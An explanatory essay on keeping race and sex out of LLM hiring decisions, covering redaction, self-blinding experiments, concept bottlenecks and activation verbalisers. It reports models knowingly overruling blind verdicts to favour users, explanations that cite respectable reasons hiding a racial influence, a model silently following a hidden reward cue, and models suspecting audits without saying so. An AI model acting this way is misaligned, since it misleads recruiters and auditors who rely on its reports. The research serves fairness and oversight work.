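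Putting the names back can also go wrong. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two language models write summaries and letters from redacted synthetic documents, then restored the original details. His program correctly replaced at least 99% of the placeholders in British English, but only 94.6% of the name placeholders in Russian, mostly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. Russian surnames change with grammatical case and often with the person's sex, so restoring a name can require group information.

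His test didn't check whether each detail returned to the right place. With several applicants, a mistake could attach one person's score to another. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that guards against some of these errors by restoring a placeholder only if its identifier matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks. If the model has altered or invented a placeholder, the software leaves it unresolved.

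The speaker shouldn't write the decider's copy in its own words, because its wording can reveal a person's group. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered word forms. A simple classifier could still tell whether the model had received a man's or a woman's name, with 83% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing.

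The main clue was the models' choice between near-synonyms. They tended to call women "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, and to use other words for men. The classifier could barely distinguish German from Turkish names. A speaker that summarised Carter's file could reveal her sex through such word choices, even without gendered words. Substituting placeholders and leaving the rest of the text unchanged avoids this. For a similar reason, bc2 discards a redaction if more than about 10% of the characters outside the placeholders have changed.

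### Asking a model to forget what it has read

It would take less work to give one model the full file and ask it to decide as if it had read the redacted one. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used 65 scenarios about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" was good for the person. They wrote each scenario for every combination of two sexes and four races, which gave 520 versions. Another 65 blinded versions mentioned neither race nor sex and used the pronoun "they".

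Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" gives the log-odds of "yes", and each one-point increase in that difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Including race and sex moved the answer up or down by an average of 1.34 logits in Qwen and 3.85 in GPT-4.1. If the probability of "yes" started at 50%, upward shifts of that size would raise it to 79% and 98%. Some of the movement reflected a systematic preference for certain groups, and both models favoured Black people.

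Christian and Mazor then tried several ways of getting the models to disregard this information. The table gives the average distance, in logits, between each model's answer and its answer to the blinded version:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenario | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Full scenario and "do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Full scenario and "ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
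| Full scenario and "what would your decision have been if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full scenario, then a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt moved the model's answers further from its blind answers, the ones it gave without being told race or sex. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing these details moved them the furthest. In the attempt that used a redacted copy, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or sex, inserted a correct version as if the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that version. The original scenario was still in the conversation, and the answers remained far from the blind ones.

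### Less group bias, but further from the blind answer

These attempts mostly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but also moved the answers away from the blind ones. After the redacted copy, neither model showed a significant effect of race or sex. Both can happen because group bias is the difference in answers between groups, while the distance is the difference between each answer and the blind one.

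Suppose the log-odds of approving a loan are −2, a 12% chance, when the model can't see the applicant's race. With the full file, they are −1.0 for a Black applicant and −1.6 for a white one, a gap of 0.6. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race might move both to +3. This would close the gap, but both applicants would then have a 95% chance of getting a loan that the blind model would probably have refused. Christian and Mazor found that asking this kind of question made models much more likely to say "yes", especially where the blind answer was "no".

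Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' race and sex, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits. If the result in another scenario moved the other way by the same amount, the average would show no bias, even though both decisions had moved away from those made without information about race and sex.

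In the loan example, the distance can matter for fairness even though the second pair of answers passes the swap test. If only some files mention race or sex, a shift that occurs whenever they are mentioned treats those applicants differently from everyone else. The shift would also lead a lender to approve loans that it shouldn't. Some of the distance may come from the wording of the instructions, since even a harmless paraphrase can change a model's answer.

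### Whether newer models can do it

Both models are well behind the current ones, but more recent work has found the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain products and organisations. The researchers asked two of the models whether they knew the items, and neither ever claimed to. Yet across all five models, real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The invented names may not have been perfect matches, but each of the five models showed the difference.

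In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what anyone could have known before 2023. The models did better on events whose outcomes they had probably seen in training than on events that happened later, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. The advantage was larger in models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning almost never referred to anything after the cutoff.

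The strongest models are better at not revealing a fact. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models scenes containing facts that their characters couldn't have known. Five of the six commercial models rarely revealed them. But changing the scene's layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of revealing speech its character hadn't heard from 0 to 21 percentage points above guessing. In hiring, though, a model needs to do more than avoid mentioning race.

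Models may do so badly at "what would you have decided?" because they are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with what they did in nine tests. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the test items. The models' predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28), so their self-predictions seem to reflect general knowledge about AI systems more than self-knowledge.

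### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor let both models obtain their blind answers instead of imagining them. They gave each one a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the reply. If the prompt contains no trace of race or sex, the reply is necessarily blind to them.

The models didn't use the tool often. Without an instruction about bias, Qwen almost never called a copy and GPT-4.1 did so 3% of the time. Telling them "Do not discriminate" made almost no difference. When told to ignore race and sex, Qwen made a call 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and sex, Qwen made a call 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%.

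The prompts that GPT-4.1 and Qwen wrote for the copy didn't always hide the person's race and sex. GPT-4.1 never stated either one after these instructions, but it left in a gendered pronoun in 33% of its calls after "ignore" and 18% after "if you didn't know". Qwen left one in 78% and 65% of its calls, and it sometimes stated the person's race or sex. Some calls also left out the question the copy was supposed to answer. These failures are a good reason to have a separate program do the redacting, with fixed rules for pronouns.

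Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave each model the copy's reply, to see what the models would do with a properly blind answer. Both models usually adopted it. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they had only read the full scenario, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

In a companion experiment, the models judged 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over cleaning, after reading both sides' accounts and learning which was the user's. The fresh copy read the same accounts labelled with letters. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The corresponding figures reported for Qwen are 85%, 94% and 89%, which can't all describe the same cases because the overall rate should lie between the other two.

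Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. The record shows that a model received a blind verdict and gave a different one, which an ordinary answer wouldn't reveal, but it doesn't show why. A model might overrule a one-word verdict because it came without an explanation.

Overruling can bring group bias back even if the copy is perfectly blind. Suppose the copy would approve 70% of applicants from each of two groups, and that the model which has read the full file accepts every "yes". If it overturns 10% of the "no" answers for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, the final approval rates are 73% and 79%. In the two-component system, the speaker should therefore be able to report the decider's score but not change it. If the speaker finds a mistake, it can point this out to the recruiter, leaving the original score on record.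 (Explaining the score is a separate problem, because the speaker didn't produce it.)

### What a redacted file still reveals

Even if the redaction program makes no mistakes, the rest of the file may reveal the applicant's group. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, using résumés and interview transcripts. They then removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and details such as being someone's wife or father. A simple classifier could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. The clues could include a job held mostly by women, or an applicant's dialect.

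Redaction also had little effect on the adverse impact ratio, which is the share of one group that passes a screening divided by the share of another. If 24% of women and 30% of men pass, the ratio is 0.8, the level at which American regulators become concerned. Redaction may have had little effect because GPT-3.5 inferred each applicant's group from the rest of the file, or because the applicants' qualifications already accounted for most of the differences in pass rates. In a separate test, Gaebler and colleagues changed names and other signals of race and sex, and the models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates. But the adverse impact ratios were too imprecise to show whether redaction had removed a preference of that size.

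Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured how much a résumé's ordinary prose reveals about the applicant's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version listed English as the applicant's only language. Most also had a few sentences on activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

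The 76% is an average over cues that the researchers wrote in equal numbers at three strengths, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary résumés. The range for faint cues is more informative because it shows that a redacted file that reveals almost nothing about a person's group to one model can reveal quite a lot to another. An employer who switches the decider to a new model should measure again how much the redacted files reveal to it.

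Recognising a candidate's background had no detectable effect on how the models screened résumés. Any difference between minority and Anglo candidates that the models shared was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This is what would happen in the two-number example if w·v were close to 0. A much larger gap appeared when the models had to choose between two résumés, but it disappeared when the researchers allowed ties.

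Such clues sometimes affect decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. When the models compared each résumé with a version that lacked these details, the gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged about 7 percentage points. Chinese men did best and Indian candidates did worst.

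Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypical details, and some could matter for a job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may suggest technical ability. They doubt that such relevance explains the whole result, partly because the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In a smaller test where only the stated languages differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models. None of the job advertisements required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model could reasonably predict that Mandarin would be useful at work.

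The most likely reason the results differ is that Chen and Xiao kept languages the same while Tan and colleagues varied them, although the two studies also used different models and job markets. Languages are easy to redact, but clues in prose are harder to remove because they are spread across sentences that may also contain relevant experience.

Redacting more than the law requires hides more information about race, but not all of it. California's law doesn't cover locations, for instance, although a neighbourhood can indicate race. Walia and colleagues found that redacting locations and more kinds of physical description removed 43.1% of the information about race that remained after the legally required redactions, leaving more than half. An employer could also edit the decider's activations, which in earlier tests reduced the effect of race even when a college was the only clue to it.

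A program that deletes a whole section should delete it from every application. When Chen and Xiao's models had to choose between two versions of a résumé, they picked the one with an extra section about 59% to 65% of the time. An applicant who lost a section could do worse simply because her résumé was shorter.

### When the decider needs the hidden fact

Blinding is appropriate only when the hidden information is irrelevant. Christian and Mazor therefore dropped age from their scenarios, since some of the decisions legally depend on it, such as whether to accept a military recruit. They also left out Native Americans, partly because two scenarios concerned immigration or travel to the United States, where Native Americans can have legal options that other groups lack. A decider that didn't know an applicant was Native American could wrongly reject her.

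Disability raises this problem in ordinary hiring. Suppose an applicant worked for 36 of the past 60 months and spent the other 24 in medical treatment. If the redaction program removes all mention of her disability, the decider sees that she worked only 60% of the time and may mark her down for an unexplained gap, even though she worked every month she could. Her redacted file is identical to that of someone who chose not to work for two years, so the decider can't treat the two applicants differently even if it should.

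A better program would replace the sensitive fact with the part that matters for the decision. It could write that the applicant was available for 36 months and worked for all of them, without saying why. Zhang's role-playing experiments offer some support for replacing information rather than deleting it. When a character hadn't fully perceived an event, he replaced it with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away", and the models stopped revealing the hidden part. They mentioned the observable part every time, compared with 32% of the time when he deleted the whole event. Those were short scenes with one hidden fact, and a job application may contain many connected ones.

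A request for an accommodation can often go to the speaker alone. If the applicant needs a sign-language interpreter at her interview, the speaker can arrange one without telling the decider. If she uses a screen reader, the employer may need to check that its payroll software works with one, but it can do that separately from scoring her experience. Sometimes the decider does need the information, for example when a driving job has a legal eyesight requirement. The program could then tell the decider whether she meets the requirement without naming her condition.

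The wording that replaces group information can still reveal something. "Unavailable for 36 months" could suggest illness, parental leave or prison, and the part that decides might penalise any of them. A vaguer phrase would reveal less but might not explain the gap. And if a model corrects for a prejudice against a dialect only when it recognises the applicant's race, hiding race removes that correction.

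Before the program runs, someone therefore has to decide which facts are relevant to which decisions, and the rules have to be the same for everyone. If the program kept the explanations for gaps in men's careers but deleted them for women's, the decider would treat the applicants unequally without knowing their sex.

An engineer can check for this by running the swap test on the redaction program. If changing the applicant's race or sex in the original file leaves the decider's copy exactly the same, the change can't affect the score.

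## Letting one module decide and another put the decision into words

After the decider scores Denise Carter's redacted file, the recruiter may ask why she got only 7 out of 10. The decider returned just a number, so another module, a verbaliser, has to write the answer. An engineer could give the verbaliser the score alone, the score and the features that produced it, Carter's whole file, or the decider's activations.

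Suppose the decider awards up to 5 points for payroll experience, 3 for knowing the employer's payroll software and 2 for an accounting qualification. Carter gets 5, 0 and 2. The true reason she lost three points is that her file shows no experience with the software.

| The verbaliser receives | What it can truthfully write | What it can invent | Whether "Black woman" can appear without having affected the score |
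|---|---|---|---|
| The score | She got 7 out of 10 | Any reason at all | Only as a guess |
| The score and the decisive features | She lost 3 points on the software | Reasons why the software matters | Not if a fixed template writes the sentence |
| The score and the whole file | Any fact about her | That one of those facts explains the score | Yes, straight from the file |
| The decider's activations | What the decider represented | Details that the decider never represented | Yes, if the decider inferred it but didn't use it, or if the verbaliser guessed it |

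### A score without reasons

Some commercial systems return only scores and write no text. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released one called Jev, which it describes as a "decision model". Software sends Jev a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. The question can ask for a choice from a list, a level on a rubric, or a yes or no. Laya, an open model from Convai Innovations, works the same way. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that companies already use Jev to score job candidates, and that software acts on such answers without a person reviewing them.

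A fixed template can turn this output into "Denise Carter scored 7 out of 10", so no group term can appear. A language model asked to explain the score alone would have to make up a reason. It might write that Carter lacks management experience, simply because applicants often lose points for that.

Jev doesn't mention groups, but its decisions can still depend on them, because an employer may send it an unredacted CV. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* with 572 real CVs from 11 occupations. They added one line to the top of each CV that either gave a name or stated the person's gender, ethnicity or region of origin. They compared Jev and Laya with two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. They also ran the unchanged CVs through each model seven times to see how much the results varied between runs. They used a separate dataset with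 known answers to check how well the models told suitable CVs from unsuitable ones.

| | Jev | Laya | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in a CV's score between runs (scale of 0 to 100) | 0.50 | 0 | 4.11 | 1.43 |
| Share of the usual top five missing from a single run | 2.9% | 0% | 29.6% | 18.3% |
| Chance of scoring a suitable CV above an unsuitable one | 63% | 52% | 65% | 64% |

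Jev's largest gap between groups was 0.37 points, favouring CVs that stated an African origin over those that stated a North American one. Many of its gaps were statistically significant, though all were small. Neither GPT-6 model showed a significant gap in scores, but Luna's largest was 0.33 points, about the same size as Jev's. Luna's scores vary so much between runs that, from this noise alone, the difference between two averages of 572 CVs has a standard error of about 4.11 × √(2/572) = 0.24 points, so a gap would have to reach roughly 0.5 points to be significant. The audit therefore shows that Jev is slightly biased, but it doesn't show that Luna is less biased.

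Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that names, more than explicit statements, drive Jev's remaining bias. The rankings support this conclusion better than the scores do. Male names lowered a CV's rank by 0.37 places, while the words "Gender: Male" lowered it by only 0.05. But the largest gap in scores came from an explicit statement of origin.

Laya gave identical answers every time, but it was barely better than chance at finding suitable candidates. Adding a single line, whatever the group, pushed 12% to 24% of its shortlisted CVs out of the top five.

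A single answer can also hide a preference that the probabilities reveal. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave twelve models questions about people, often with text that didn't say who had done something. Jev chose "unknown" for 99.5% of these ambiguous questions, but more of the remaining probability went to the stereotyped answer. If it gave "unknown" 90%, the grandfather 8% and the grandson 2%, a verbaliser that received only the top answer would report no preference, although the model rated the grandfather four times as likely as the grandson. The researchers cite another study in which removing the "unknown" option turned abstentions into confident stereotyped answers, and an employer with one place to fill has no "unknown" option either.

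### The features that decided

For Carter, a program could pass the verbaliser three entries: payroll experience, 5 of 5; payroll software, 0 of 3; qualification, 2 of 2. A template would then write, "Denise Carter scored 7 out of 10. She lost 3 points because her file shows no experience with the payroll software." Her name and the word "she" come from the private table, so the output contains a little group information that the decider never had, though none of it appears in the reason given for the lost points.

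Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains*, built a system along these lines to help robots understand what people are doing with objects. Neural networks find the hands and objects in a video, and a program turns the result into symbols that show, for example, whether a hand is touching a cup. The system then uses rules to infer the current action and the likely next one. It records the events behind each inference, and simple templates can put that record into words.

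Such a trace starts only after the neural networks have produced their outputs. In hiring, it would likewise leave out how a model got from Carter's file to the entry "payroll software: 0". If the model credits vague claims about software more readily for men than for women, the template will accurately report an unfair score.

A similar design has a longer history in machine learning. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict concepts that people had chosen, and then to make the final prediction from those concepts alone:

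x → c → y,

where x is the input, c the concepts and y the decision. A user can correct a concept and watch the decision change. If Carter's file mentions the payroll software under an old name, the recruiter could change the 0 to a 3, and her score would rise to 10. The recruiter can therefore test the explanation as well as read it. This breaks down if the last step also receives x directly. That creates a side channel around the concepts, and a list of concepts would then omit whatever came through it, including race.

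*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a concept's score may carry more information than its name suggests, even without a side channel. Training ensures that the part of the network reserved for a concept can predict that concept, but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. Suppose the score for "knows the software" is 0.95 for men who know it and 0.90 for women who know it. An explanation would list the same concept for both, but the final step could learn to reward the extra 0.05. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes that difference, but it doesn't help if the model wrongly gives women a 0 more often than men.

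The Jev audit illustrates the problem. Each model judged every CV on seven criteria, such as required skills, seniority and education, and a fixed formula combined these judgments into the score. A template could therefore list the criteria that had lowered an applicant's score. But Jev judged the criteria from the full CV, so the gaps between groups must have come from those judgments. An explanation would present the gaps as differences in, say, seniority.

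Several recent systems use concept bottlenecks with language models. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model with fixed weights makes the final prediction from the concepts' names and scores. Users can correct, remove or add concepts. Because the model uses the names, their wording can affect the prediction. "Led a student society" and "led a Black student society" may describe the same experience, but the longer name gives the model a group term. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), some systems use concepts that a language model proposed. An employer would need to check those concepts for group terms and proxies.

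*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than a hundred thousand concepts built in. If "woman" were one of them, an engineer could try switching it off while the model scores an application and leaving it on while the model puts the decision into words. The engineer would still need to run a swap test on the edited model.

### Explaining a decision from the whole file

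A verbaliser that reads Carter's whole file can write a fuller answer, such as "Carter is a Black woman with eight years in payroll, but her career has been narrow." The first half is true, but the narrow career is an invented reason for her score, since the decider gave her full marks for experience. A recruiter would also assume that her race and sex affected the score, because the sentence mentions them in explaining it.

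The reverse error is harder to notice. If the decider did respond to race, the verbaliser could cite a respectable reason from the file, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with otherwise identical résumés. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process behind the decision. One of Sun's remedies is to identify the parts of the input that mattered most and use them to guide the explanation. That moves the design closer to one based on decisive features.

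Making the decision first and passing it to the verbaliser prevents some errors. In 2022, Meta's Cicero did this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a planning module that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages to further those plans. When Cicero proposed a joint attack, the message was based on a separately computed plan. But a message that furthers a plan doesn't have to explain it, and may mention only the parts that will win support. Similarly, a hiring verbaliser that receives the score will report it correctly, but may still give reasons selected to please the recruiter.

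Training the verbaliser on recruiters' ratings could make this worse. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why with an imaginary vault. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, the AI needs to represent the tampering to predict the picture. Its developers want to train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there. They can mark its answers only in cases they understand themselves.

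A reporter could earn full marks by translating the AI's own information into words, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. It could also earn full marks as a "human simulator", by working out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both methods give the same answers in training because people reach the right conclusion in those cases. When the thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

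Suppose a decider marks an applicant down because she writes in African American English. A direct translator would name the dialect as the reason, while a human simulator would give the reason a recruiter would expect, perhaps an unclear cover letter. A recruiter who sees only the file and the score can't tell which explanation is true and may well prefer the one about the cover letter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training works. The difficulty concerns facts that the people giving feedback can't observe, but an engineer can use a swap test to find out whether an applicant's race changed her score.

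Swap test results could therefore serve as correct answers for training a verbaliser. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried something similar with hints. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: B", removed the hint, and recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict the outcome.

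On new questions, the trained copy's prediction was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half of all cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, reached 58.1%, so a copy seems to have some advantage in explaining the original model.

An employer who wants to know whether race affected one particular score should still run the swap test, because running it is more reliable than predicting its result. A trained verbaliser might be more useful for choosing which of the hundreds of details in a file to test. The researchers say that in high-stakes cases, people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

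### Reading the decider's activations

A verbaliser that reads activations starts from what happened inside the decider, not from the file. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described how Anthropic trains one:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives a single activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
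2. A reconstructor, made from another copy, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to shrink it further.

The verbaliser can succeed only by writing down what the reconstructor needs. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

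In the two-number example, suppose the decider has inferred from the wording of Carter's redacted file that she is a Black woman, so that h = (1, 3). From the description "experienced in payroll", the reconstructor might produce (0.4, 3), a squared distance of 0.36. From "a Black woman experienced in payroll", it might produce (1, 3), a distance of 0. The verbaliser therefore gets a higher reward for mentioning her race and sex. Because the reward depends on h and not on w, it is just as high when the decider ignores race and sex in scoring her, as it does with w = (0, 2). A group term in the description can therefore be accurate about what the decider represented but wrong as an explanation of the score.

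The descriptions revealed users' gender or occupation when the text only implied it, but they also contained many false claims about the text. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words. A single mention of an applicant's ethnicity would therefore be weak evidence that the decider had inferred it.

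Editing the description of an activation can show whether its content affects what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after an instruction revealing that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the original activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. An engineer could change "Black woman" to "white man" in the same way and see whether Carter's score moved. This would test whether the decider uses the information as well as whether the information is present.

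Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" had not caused the unexpected reply. Using the descriptions, they found faulty training examples that paired requests translated into English with replies in the original language.

A verbaliser can also add stereotypes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other traits fitted their name. In another, the researchers shuffled the traits so that names gave no clue to them. They then used verbalisers to answer questions about the people from the models' activations. One method named the right country 72% of the time when traits fitted the names and 3% of the time when they didn't. With the shuffled biographies,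 its answers matched the original, stereotypical traits better than the ones the model had learned, because they were mostly guesses based on the names.

In a hiring system, such a verbaliser might report that the decider represented an applicant as Black when only the verbaliser had made that connection. The experiment used older methods, not natural language autoencoders, which are trained to help rebuild the activation and so are under some pressure to stick to it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could also infer things the activation doesn't contain.

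These descriptions may be more useful to auditors than to recruiters, because models can often detect when they are being audited. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned any suspicion. An auditor could run the same check on a hiring test before relying on its result.

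### When a spoken label reaches the next decision

Separating the modules controls the decider's input when it first scores a file. But in a conversation, the speaker's output from one turn can become part of the decider's input on the next.

Suppose the speaker tells the recruiter, "The folder belongs to Denise Carter, the Black woman you interviewed on Tuesday. She scored 7." The recruiter replies, "We have one place left. Should it go to her or to Applicant 5?" To work out who "her" refers to, a carelessly built system sends the decider the whole conversation. If the decider takes off half a point when it reads "Black woman", Carter's score drops from 7 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second, which puts her behind Applicant 5, who has 6.8. The first decision passes the swap test and the second fails it, although nobody has changed the decider or the redacted file.

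Let r₁ and r₂ be the recruiter's two messages, u₁ the speaker's reply to the first, and d₂ the second decision. Group information can reach d₂ in several ways:

- g → u₁ → d₂, when the decider reads the speaker's reply.
- g → r₁ → d₂, when it reads the recruiter's original request for the Black woman's folder.
- g → u₁ → r₂ → d₂, when the speaker's label affects what the recruiter writes next.

A verbaliser that receives only the score or the decisive features, and uses a template without group terms, keeps the label out of u₁. This doesn't keep the label out of the decision, because r₁ already contains the label. A verbaliser that reads the whole file or the activations is more likely to put the label into u₁ as well.

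What the decider reads at the second turn matters more. A program can work out that "her" means [Applicant 3] and send the decider only the two redacted files, or compare the stored scores. Either way, nothing the speaker or the recruiter wrote reaches the decider. A concept bottleneck gives the same protection if it takes its concepts only from the redacted files. If it also reads the conversation, the words "Black woman" can change the concept scores. Deleting group terms from the conversation is less secure, because ordinary word choices can still reveal a person's sex.

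Some deciding modules need to read the conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how Cicero's planner was designed to do this so that the system could infer other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages. How the planner used those messages mattered because a model trained only to imitate people can learn spurious links between messages and moves, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A rival could then exploit the model by thanking it for agreeing to leave Paris when it had agreed to nothing. Cicero's planner started from predictions based on human play but improved on them by calculating which moves would serve each player.

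A recruiter may also have something relevant to add, such as "She told me she used that software for two years in her last job." This could raise Carter's score from 7 to 10, so the decider should have it. A program could add "[Applicant 3]: two years with the payroll software" to the redacted file and leave out the rest of the message, including the label.

But the recruiter's choice of which facts to pass on may itself depend on the applicant's group. A recruiter who explains the gaps in a white applicant's file but not those in Carter's changes the scores using only job-related facts. No arrangement of modules can prevent this, because the recruiter chooses what to explain. An employer can reduce it by requiring recruiters to ask the same follow-up questions about every applicant, and a verbaliser can avoid encouraging it by leaving out labels that the recruiter doesn't need. A swap test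 on the whole conversation would detect a label that reached the decider, but it would miss the recruiter's selective help if the tester kept the recruiter's messages the same in both versions.
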